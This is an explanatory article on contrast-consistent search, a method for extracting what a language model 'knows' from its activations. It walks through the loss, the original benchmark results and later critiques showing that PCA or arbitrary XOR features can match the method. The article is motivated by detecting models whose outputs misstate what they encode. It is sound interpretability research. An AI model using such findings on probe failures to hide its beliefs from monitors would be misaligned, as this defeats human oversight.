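# Critiques of Contrast-Consistent Search as a Way to Find Out What a Language Model Knows

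## What is contrast-consistent search, and what was it said to show?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for extracting yes-or-no answers from the internal workings of a language model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and Burns and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. CCS fits a small classifier to the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement, without using true-or-false labels. The hope is that this classifier will separate the statements the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Researchers still use the method, and *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) provides a software package for it. CCS has drawn criticism since the month it appeared, much of it about why the method works when it does.

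CCS was developed because a model's statements are an unreliable guide to the information it holds. A model that imitates human text will pick up common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters fail to catch. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information about the world that a model encodes, whether or not its output states it. The usual way to look for such information is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, on statements that people have marked true or false. But people can only mark statements whose truth they know, and the cases that matter most for safety are those where a model encodes information its supervisors lack. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe trained on labels learns to predict the labels, so if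 the labellers share a false belief, the probe may do better by tracking that belief than the truth.

### The procedure

CCS starts from a list of questions with two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?". For each question $q_i$, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question that differ only in the answer attached. For example, $x_i^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x_i^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". One half of each pair is true and the other is false, but the experimenter doesn't have to label which is which.

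The experimenter then runs both texts through the model and records the activations, the vector of numbers $\phi(x)$ that a chosen layer computes for each text. By default, Burns and colleagues took them from the last layer, at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only the probe is trained, and the model is left unchanged.

The two halves of a pair differ in an uninteresting way as well as an interesting one: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation is meant to remove this difference. The experimenter averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that mean from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own mean:

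$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Suppose that one coordinate of the activations is 8 for true "Yes" texts, 6 for false "Yes" texts, 4 for true "No" texts and 2 for false "No" texts, and that "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. The mean is then 7 for the "Yes" texts and 3 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's mean leaves every true text at 1 and every false text at −1, so the coordinate no longer depends on the answer word. Without this step, a probe could separate the two texts in every pair by detecting the word "Yes", which would satisfy the training objective perfectly without showing which answer is true. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but they report that this matters less than subtracting the mean.

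The probe is a linear function followed by a sigmoid $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations and $b$ a constant. The output is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the CCS loss, which has two terms. The consistency loss is the penalty when the probabilities for the two halves of a pair do not add up to one, and the confidence loss is the penalty that stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything:

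$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Burns and colleagues add the consistency and confidence losses and average the sum over all contrast pairs. They train probes from ten random initialisations and keep the one with the lowest loss.

A probe might output 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 for "Are cats mammals? No". The outputs sum to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total loss is 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Roger (2023) points out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the constant output with the lowest total loss is 0.4, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The confidence loss would be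 no use by itself either, since a probe could bring it to zero by outputting 0 for every text, which would make the consistency loss 1.0.

To answer a question, one averages what the two halves imply about "Yes":

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]$$

With outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below it as the other. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call this yes-or-no rule the induced classifier in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+)$ is larger than $p(x_i^-)$. Since the sigmoid preserves order, that happens exactly when $\theta^\top(\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-))$ is positive. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of the difference between the two activations along the direction $\theta$,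 and the constant $b$ has no effect on it.

The averaged figure of 0.85 doesn't measure the model's own confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4. Training will push those outputs toward 0.99 and 0.01, because that lowers the loss whatever the model's own probabilities are. At best, the probe shows which statements the model treats as true and which as false.

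### Which end is true

Nothing in the loss fixes which end of the direction means "true". A probe that outputs 1 for the true half of every pair and 0 for the false half has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that gets every pair backwards. (Away from these extremes the original formula does prefer one orientation, for a bad reason. Reversing the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which cost 0.02 in place of 0.05, simply because the formula favours low numbers. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version in which both cost 0.02.)

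Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the probe both ways on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy, so a probe that gets 30% of the answers right is reported as getting 70% right. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. It needs labels, but only enough to make one binary choice. It also means that no CCS probe can score below 50%. Under this rule, guessing by coin toss on a 400-question test set would average about 52%.

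In principle, the labels aren't needed. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false side. Burns and colleagues describe this in an appendix but did not use it in their evaluations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The standard method still doesn't determine the sign, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) treats choosing it as a separate step that any completely unsupervised version has to supply.

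### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment in film and product reviews, topics of news and encyclopedia articles, inference from one sentence to another, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense about physical objects. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced between the two answers, and used 60% for training, without labels, and the rest for testing. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

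They compared CCS with two other ways of getting an answer. The first, called zero-shot, means asking the model directly and taking the answer it rates as more probable. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until half of the answers fell on each side, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The second was a probe trained with labels on the same activations, which they treated as a ceiling.

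| Model | Design | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS, each dataset separately | CCS, all datasets together | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder-only | 64.3% | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | encoder-only | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | decoder-only | 56.0% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 78.1% |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 58.8% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 89.8% |
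| T0 | encoder-decoder | 90.5% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 83.7% |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, four points above the calibrated answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much between prompt wordings. This was surprising for a method that uses neither labels nor the model's output. But the gain was uneven across models. T5 gained 12.7 points, more than half of the total, while UnifiedQA and DeBERTa gained about two each and RoBERTa lost two. PCA on contrast differences averaged 70.1% without a consistency loss. It classifies by the direction of greatest variance in the differences between paired activations.

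Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out the gap between UnifiedQA, at 84.8%, and GPT-J, at 62.1%. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 further trained to answer questions. GPT-J was the only decoder-only model in the test. Like the GPT and Llama models, it reads from left to right and predicts the next token, so of the models tested it most resembles the systems people would want to examine. A probe trained with labels reached 78.1% on GPT-J's activations, so they did contain the information. RoBERTa, which has a different design, did about as badly as GPT-J, so design can't be the whole explanation.

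Roger speculates that the last layer of GPT-J retains mainly what helps to predict the next token. Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse at that layer, while probes eight layers earlier did better. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a decoder-only model. It scored 93% on Amazon product reviews and 87% on IMDB film reviews, but only 59% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and 54% on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another.

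Burns and colleagues also wanted to show that CCS does more than repeat the model's output. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as a US life expectancy of 10 years, to tempt the models into answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In their own check, however, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd prefix may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS could serve as a lie detector. CCS was also less robust when applied to activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that produces the text, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

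DeBERTa provides a clearer example. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon reviews in a format that made its output at the final token nearly useless for the task. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the output.

### From a consistent probe to knowledge

A probe could score well on questions that people have already answered without reading the model's knowledge, and Burns and colleagues ask in what sense their method finds "truth". Part of their answer is that probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, slightly better than probes trained on each task directly, so it can't just be exploiting quirks of a single dataset. They did normalise the activations of each new dataset separately, which requires unlabelled examples from it. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively deceiving anyone, and they note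 that it can only work where the model is evaluating whether its input is true.

The consistency loss is there because, if a model keeps track of what is true, its probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to one. Most properties of a text don't behave like that. The topic of a question, for example, is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that responds to topic might output 0.9 for both, for a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Burns expected the features that satisfy them to be few enough to tell apart with a little more information. On this view, a probe that is both consistent and confident has probably found what the model knows.

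## Does the accuracy come from the consistency loss or from the contrast pairs?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs produce nearly all of CCS's accuracy and that the loss adds little. His evidence came from the original paper, in which Burns and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the differences between paired activations. One was PCA. The other, which Burns and colleagues call bimodal salience search and Emmons calls linear discriminant analysis, looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

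| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of these five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 62.6% | 76.8% | 60.7% | 69.7% | 79.3% | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| PCA | 64.6% | 76.5% | 59.9% | 66.7% | 78.3% | 69.2% | 58.9% |

(These figures are from the first version of the paper, which puts PCA at 69.2% where the figure quoted earlier was 70.1%.)

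The simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Those percentages somewhat overstate how close they come, since guessing already gets half the answers right. PCA gains 2.0 points over the calibrated zero-shot answers, half of CCS's gain. On T0, which the mean leaves out, PCA trails CCS by almost 19 points. Still, the simpler methods achieve most of the improvement from 50% to CCS's 71% without using the CCS loss.

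Emmons suggested that the remaining gap might exist because CCS learns a constant $b$, which could give it a better threshold than PCA's fixed threshold of zero. This can't be right as it stands, because $b$ has no effect on the final answers. It can only influence which direction training finds. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) also note that $b$ doesn't affect the answers in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*.

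### What PCA has in common with the loss

Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the scores that a direction $\theta$ gives to the two halves of a pair, so that $s^+ = \theta^\top\tilde{\phi}(x^+)$ and likewise for $s^-$. PCA picks the unit-length direction that maximises the variance of $s^+ - s^-$. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Normalisation has already set both averages to zero, which leaves

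$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \underbrace{E[(s^+)^2] + E[(s^-)^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2E[s^+ s^-]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose, and Schouten and Bloem credit it to Belrose and colleagues. The confidence part grows as scores move away from zero. The consistency part grows when the two halves of a pair get scores of opposite sign. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

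PCA's success doesn't show that consistency, the basic idea of CCS, is irrelevant, because a useful direction still gives opposite answers to opposite claims. Farquhar and colleagues overstate the difference between the methods when they write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely. The comparison does show that the sigmoid, the squared penalties and the gradient training add little on these datasets.

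PCA favors opposite scores less strongly than CCS does, though. A pair with scores of 5 and 3 contributes 25 + 9 − 30 = 4, the same as a pair with scores of 1 and −1, because only the gap between the scores counts and not their midpoint. CCS would turn 5 and 3 into probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.95, which labels both halves true and gives a loss of about 1.8. For 1 and −1, the loss is about 0.07. If the two methods ever give different results, they should do so where some direction has both large gaps and midpoints far from zero.

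### Untrained probes and spare directions

If the accuracy comes mainly from the contrast pairs, an untrained probe, which has a random direction, should already do fairly well. Roger tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Untrained probes averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets. Picking the better of the two orientations accounts for only a couple of those percentage points.

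Burns replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth, and he doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets. He seems to have been right about the random probes. Fry and colleagues later tested them on activations from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. Averaged over these and five datasets, random probes scored 64% and CCS scored 71%. But CCS training added nothing on GPT-Neo, a decoder-only model, where random probes scored 56.0% and CCS scored 55.1%. A probe trained with labels reached 75.8% on the same model.

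Roger also tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. He trained a probe, then a second with its direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 20 rounds (he credits the idea to Belrose). On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over the whole series. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the direction that encodes the model's beliefs. Since mixtures of good candidates are often good too, he estimated that choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of further information.

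This inference is less certain than the experimental result. Burns pointed out that many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space and all give the same answers. Roger gave a simple example in the discussion. If every true text sits at (1, …, 1) and every false text at (−1, …, −1), each coordinate is a perfect classifier, and the coordinates are all at right angles to one another. The 20 probes may therefore all be measuring one feature. Roger found some support for this when removing the single direction that joins the average true text to the average false text reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. The 20 rounds do show that low loss and high accuracy don't identify a unique direction.

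His measurements of the loss on new questions are more direct evidence of where the accuracy comes from. On the test set, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than the best constant output, and they often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false with high confidence. They still got the answers right because the true half of a pair usually scored higher than the false half. The neatly separated outputs in the original paper's histogram came from training data. Burns accepted this correction but thought it mattered little, since one can always add the questions of interest to the unlabelled training set. That is a fair defence of CCS as a clustering method, but consistency can't explain the probes' accuracy on the test set, because they were often accurate there without being consistent.

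Fry and colleagues found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of reading-comprehension questions, CCS gave more confident outputs for UnifiedQA's encoder than for its decoder, but it was right 52% of the time on the encoder and 98% on the decoder. They recommend that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities.

### How closely the methods agree

Two methods can have equal accuracy and get different questions right, so Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers themselves. Two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independence would predict, which they take as support for Emmons. The support is fairly mild, because any two methods that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will also agree more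 often than that, and the decomposition above already implies that CCS and PCA should not be expected to be independent.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried k-means, which sorts the contrast differences into two groups around two centres. On Chinchilla-70B, a decoder-only model from DeepMind, k-means and PCA generally did as well as CCS or better across the layers they tested. At layer 30, which they used for their main experiments, both also varied less between random seeds than CCS did. Part of CCS's disadvantage comes from the scoring, because Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds, whereas the original recipe keeps only the lowest-loss probe of ten. But if CCS needs ten attempts to match k-means, its consistency loss isn't adding much to its accuracy.

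### When most of the answers are "Yes"

If the accuracy depends on how the pairs are prepared, a fault in the preparation should hurt every method that uses them. Angsten and Hays describe such a fault in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. Normalisation gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average along every direction, including the direction of truth, so it relies on the two answers being correct equally often, as they were in the original datasets.

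Normalisation can remove information about truth when the answers are unbalanced, as the coordinate from the earlier example shows. If "Yes" is always correct, only two of its four values occur, 8 for the true "Yes" texts and 2 for the false "No" texts. Subtracting the group means turns them all into 0, which erases the information about truth. If "Yes" is correct for a share $r$ of the questions, the gap between the halves after normalisation is $4(1-r)$ when "Yes" is correct and $-4r$ when "No" is. At $r = 0.5$ the gaps are 2 and −2. At $r = 0.9$ they are 0.4 and −3.6, so a little noise is enough to reverse the answer to any of the nine in ten questions where "Yes" is correct. The variance of the gaps, $16r(1-r)$, also falls from 4 to 1.44, which makes PCA more likely to find a different direction.

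CCS held up better on real activations than this suggests. Angsten and Hays found that it got considerably worse on IMDB film reviews once the split reached 20/80, and on RTE only from 10/90. It was surprisingly robust on some datasets. Even so, the answers to the questions that matter for safety may be very lopsided. Their example is whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, to which the answer is hopefully almost always "no".

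This weakens the claim that CCS needs no labels. The training step doesn't use them, but someone used them to build the balanced training set. When a question offers two candidate answers, shuffling their order balances the pairs without anyone knowing which answer is correct. Shuffling doesn't work for plain yes-or-no questions, so their balance has to be known or assumed.

### Rewriting the loss

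Fry and colleagues tried to work out what CCS is really optimising. They proposed that it looks for a direction with large gaps between the halves of a pair and small midpoints. The small midpoints matter because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends: if both scores are far above zero, both outputs are close to 1 however large the gap is. Their midpoint-displacement loss expresses this trade-off without a sigmoid:

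$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the average of $(s^+ - s^-)^2$, $\sigma_m^2$ is the average of $(s^+ + s^-)^2$, and $\theta$ has length one. The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the differences $s^+ - s^-$ affect the objective, and the method is PCA on contrast differences. Raising $\lambda$ penalises pairs whose midpoints are far from zero, which PCA does not do.

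With $\lambda$ chosen to imitate CCS, the new probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the CCS probes (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). This is a close match, since CCS probes from different seeds averaged only 0.78 with one another. PCA's similarity to the CCS probes was just 0.17, yet its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. With $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy, the new loss scored 75.6%, but Fry and colleagues used labels to choose $\lambda$, so this figure doesn't show an improvement in unsupervised probing. They conclude that several losses work about equally well and that the gap between paired activations drives CCS's success.

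Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with only one of the loss's two terms, using five datasets where full CCS does well. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%, close to the 87% to 100% of full CCS. With the consistency loss alone, it ranged from 60% to 70%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the motivation for CCS. The confidence loss doesn't even link the probe's outputs for the two halves of a pair. In the symmetrical version they used, a probe that outputs 0.99 for both has almost no loss.

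The consistency loss did badly on its own even when Schouten and Bloem stopped the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which is usually thought to be the confidence loss's only role. They did this by fixing the length of $\theta$ and excluding directions in which the training data don't vary at all. They think the consistency loss is too easy to satisfy along directions where the activations barely vary. For example, scores of 0.01 and 0.01 give probabilities that add up to 1.005, while scores of 3 and −2.8 give 1.010. The consistency loss is therefore lower for the first pair, although only the second pair marks one answer as true and the other as false. The confidence loss corrects this by pushing the probe toward directions of high variance, and the direction that separates true answers from false ones often happens to be one of these.

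What one should want, they argue, is relative contrast consistency: the sum of the two scores should be small compared with the scores themselves. They express this in two ways. One takes the ratio

$$\frac{\sum (s^+ + s^-)^2}{\sum \left[(s^+)^2 + (s^-)^2\right]}$$

which is 0 when the halves always get exactly opposite scores and 2 when they always get identical ones. The other subtracts the denominator from the numerator, which leaves $2\sum s^+ s^-$. That is the consistency part of Belrose's decomposition with the confidence part removed, and it is also what the loss of Fry and colleagues amounts to at $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Minimising either version is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns a ranked list of directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how well it meets the criterion. There are no random starting points, so the result doesn't vary between seeds.

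On activations from the answer word, where CCS was reliable, both versions matched it almost exactly, and so did PCA. The methods separated at the full stop after the answer:

| Dataset (full-stop activations) | CCS, median of 30 seeds | PCA | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Countries of cities | 98% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% |
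| IMDB reviews | 88% | 87% | 89% | 88% |

PCA probably failed on three of these because another direction had larger variance overall. Its second direction still scored 92% on the Amazon reviews and 97% on the cities. These results limit Emmons's conclusion. Contrast pairs plus PCA are enough when truth is the largest difference between the halves, as it often is at the answer word, but when it isn't, a criterion that favours opposite scores can raise accuracy from chance to 99%. Schouten and Bloem thus support the idea behind the consistency loss better than the original experiments did, but they also show that the loss itself is a clumsy way to apply that idea and can be replaced.

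Their method also shows when a dataset contains more than one contrast. For the Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. For COPA, the test of cause and effect, two stood out, and the direction with the highest relative consistency classified only 53% of the answers correctly. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction tracked whether an outcome was pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", it gave a high score to the guests going hungry and a low one to the guests being gracious. The second direction picked the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes, but finding that out required labels.

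## Can consistency under negation single out what a model knows?

Schouten and Bloem's results suggest that searching for a direction that gives opposite answers to opposite claims can lead to a useful one. But a direction can meet this condition and have nothing to do with truth. In 2023, two groups argued that this problem is inherent in the method. Levinstein and Herrmann argued from the rules of probability, and Farquhar and colleagues from the CCS loss.

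### Coherence and truth

For any proposition $A$, the probabilities of $A$ and not-$A$ add up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann point out in their June 2023 preprint that $A$ doesn't have to be "$x$ is true". It could be "$x$ is true and has the property $P$", where $P$ might be "is commonly believed". The negation of that is "$x$ is false or lacks $P$", so

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

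The same goes for "$x$ is true or has $P$". They conclude that coherence, meaning conformity to the rules of probability, can't distinguish an encoding of truth from encodings of other concepts.

The identity is correct, but CCS doesn't quite check it. CCS applies the same probe to both halves of a pair, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would test whether not-$x$ is true and commonly believed, not whether $x$ is false or unpopular. Suppose most people think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. "Yes" is then commonly believed but false, and "No" is true but not commonly believed, so the probe gives both halves 0. Its consistency loss is 1, while a probe that answers 0.4 to everything has a total loss of only 0.20. A probe for "true or commonly believed" would give both halves 1 and do even worse. CCS therefore penalises both properties on exactly the questions where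 they differ from truth.

A probe for "commonly believed" alone gets a lower loss than one for the conjunction. People who think the Wall is visible also reject the claim that it isn't, so the probe outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", which gives zero loss even though the answer is wrong. The probe incurs a loss only where most people have no opinion, because it then outputs 0 for both halves of the pair. Levinstein and Herrmann also mention this property, and it supports their conclusion better than the conjunction does.

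Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a stricter test of coherence, which checked all the standard axioms of probability, would rule out some properties, but they think it would not come close to isolating truth. Majority belief could fail such a test. If one person believes both $A$ and $B$, a second believes only $A$ and a third believes only $B$, then a majority believes $A$ and a majority believes $B$, but only one person in three believes "$A$ and $B$". A consistent person's beliefs would always pass, however mistaken that person was.

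A model's own knowledge might not pass a consistency test. In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that even a very capable system would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them is so demanding, even approximately. Consistency between a statement and its negation is much less demanding, so this objection is more of a problem for stricter successors to CCS than for CCS itself.

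### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, whether or not it has anything to do with the answer. Their Theorem 1 states that the probe with

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

has a CCS loss of zero, and that its induced classifier is $h$. The proof only requires putting these outputs into the loss. The consistency loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence loss is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is always 0. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + (1 - (1-h))] = h$.

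For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are":

| Question | Correct answer is "Yes" | Truth probe on "Yes" / "No" | $h$ | Probe for $h$ on "Yes" / "No" | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Is 22+59=237? | 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 |

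Both probes have zero loss, although the second gets only two of the four answers right. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to four questions, and for each of them there is a probe with zero loss.

This seems to conflict with Burns and colleagues' claim that few features are consistent in this way. A probe that detected only "Is" would indeed output 1 for both halves and have a high loss. But the probe in the theorem responds to the first word and the answer word together, outputting 1 for "Is" with "Yes" and for "Are" with "No". Any property of the question becomes consistent when combined with the answer word in this way. Truth has the same structure, since whether "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true depends on both a fact about cats and the answer given.

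Real probes end in a sigmoid, so they never output exactly 0 or 1, and Theorem 1 describes a limit they can only approach. Theorem 2 covers probes with intermediate outputs. For any probe $p$ and any set of answers $g$, there is another probe that gives exactly the answers $g$ and has the same loss as $p$. It keeps $p$'s outputs wherever $p$ agrees with $g$, and replaces both outputs by one minus their value wherever $p$ disagrees.

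Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for instance, become 0.1 and 0.8. The sums 1.1 and 0.9 miss 1 by the same amount, so the consistency loss doesn't change. The confidence loss doesn't change either in the symmetrical version that Farquhar and colleagues use:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1 - p(x_i^+),\, 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

This is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ in both cases, and the total loss stays at 0.02. They made the correction because they saw no reason to want the original formula's bias toward low outputs. This theorem needs the correction to hold exactly, while Theorem 1 holds with either formula. Keeping the original formula wouldn't solve the problem for CCS, since a preference for low outputs isn't a preference for truth.

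### Can a linear probe express these features?

The theorems show that such probes exist as functions from texts to numbers, but not that a linear probe can compute those functions from a model's activations, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. In their forum post, they add that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else, because nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that if CCS works, it is because of inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to settle on one solution when many fit equally well.

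Requiring the probe to be linear may not restrict it much on the training questions. If the activations have more coordinates than there are training texts, and no text's activations are a linear combination of the others', a linear probe can fit almost any split of the questions by memorising them. Carrying a split over to new questions is harder, because the model has to encode the combination of the feature and the answer word along a separate direction.

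Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised this issue in the comments on the post. Farquhar and colleagues had added "Banana" to both halves of some pairs and "Shed" to both halves of the others, and many CCS probes learned to tell the two groups apart. This confused Marks because a probe that detects "Banana" would give both halves of a pair the same output and have a high loss. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the inserted word and the answer word. The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true.

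A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from two separate features. If the four combinations are the corners of a square, the exclusive-or groups the opposite corners together, and no straight line separates one diagonal from the other. The model therefore has to supply a third coordinate. Here is what the three coordinates could look like, with the third equal to 1 when the first two match (this is the exclusive-or with its sign reversed):

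| End of the text | Answer word | Inserted word | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Normalisation sets the answer-word coordinate to 0 everywhere. It doesn't change the third coordinate, which already averages 0 among the "positive" texts and among the "negative" ones, because it is 1 for half the texts in each group and −1 for the other half. Taking the difference between the two halves of a pair then cancels the inserted word and gives 2 on the third coordinate for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair. This separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, and PCA and k-means can find the split just as CCS can.

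More normalisation might not solve the problem. Shah noted that on film reviews the intended probe is itself an exclusive-or of the review's sentiment and the answer word. A procedure that removed all such combinations would remove the answer along with the distractors.

Marks still doubted that models would encode exclusive-ors of unrelated features. Shah suggested that a model with coordinates for two features and their exclusive-or can read off any logical combination of the two, which could be useful in later layers. But $N$ features would need $2^N - 1$ directions. Three features would need seven, including three pairwise exclusive-ors and one three-way exclusive-or. Marks also argued that if models did encode exclusive-ors, a probe trained on data where one feature never varies couldn't distinguish the target feature from its exclusive-or with the constant one. The probe should then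 fail when the constant feature changes, but in practice linear probes often still work after such changes.

Marks tested the claim expecting to refute it, and reported the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (XOR means exclusive-or). He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He used labels to train probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no apparent use for that information. It could still do so after Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS's normalisation does. In every case he examined, he found probes with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the exclusive-or.

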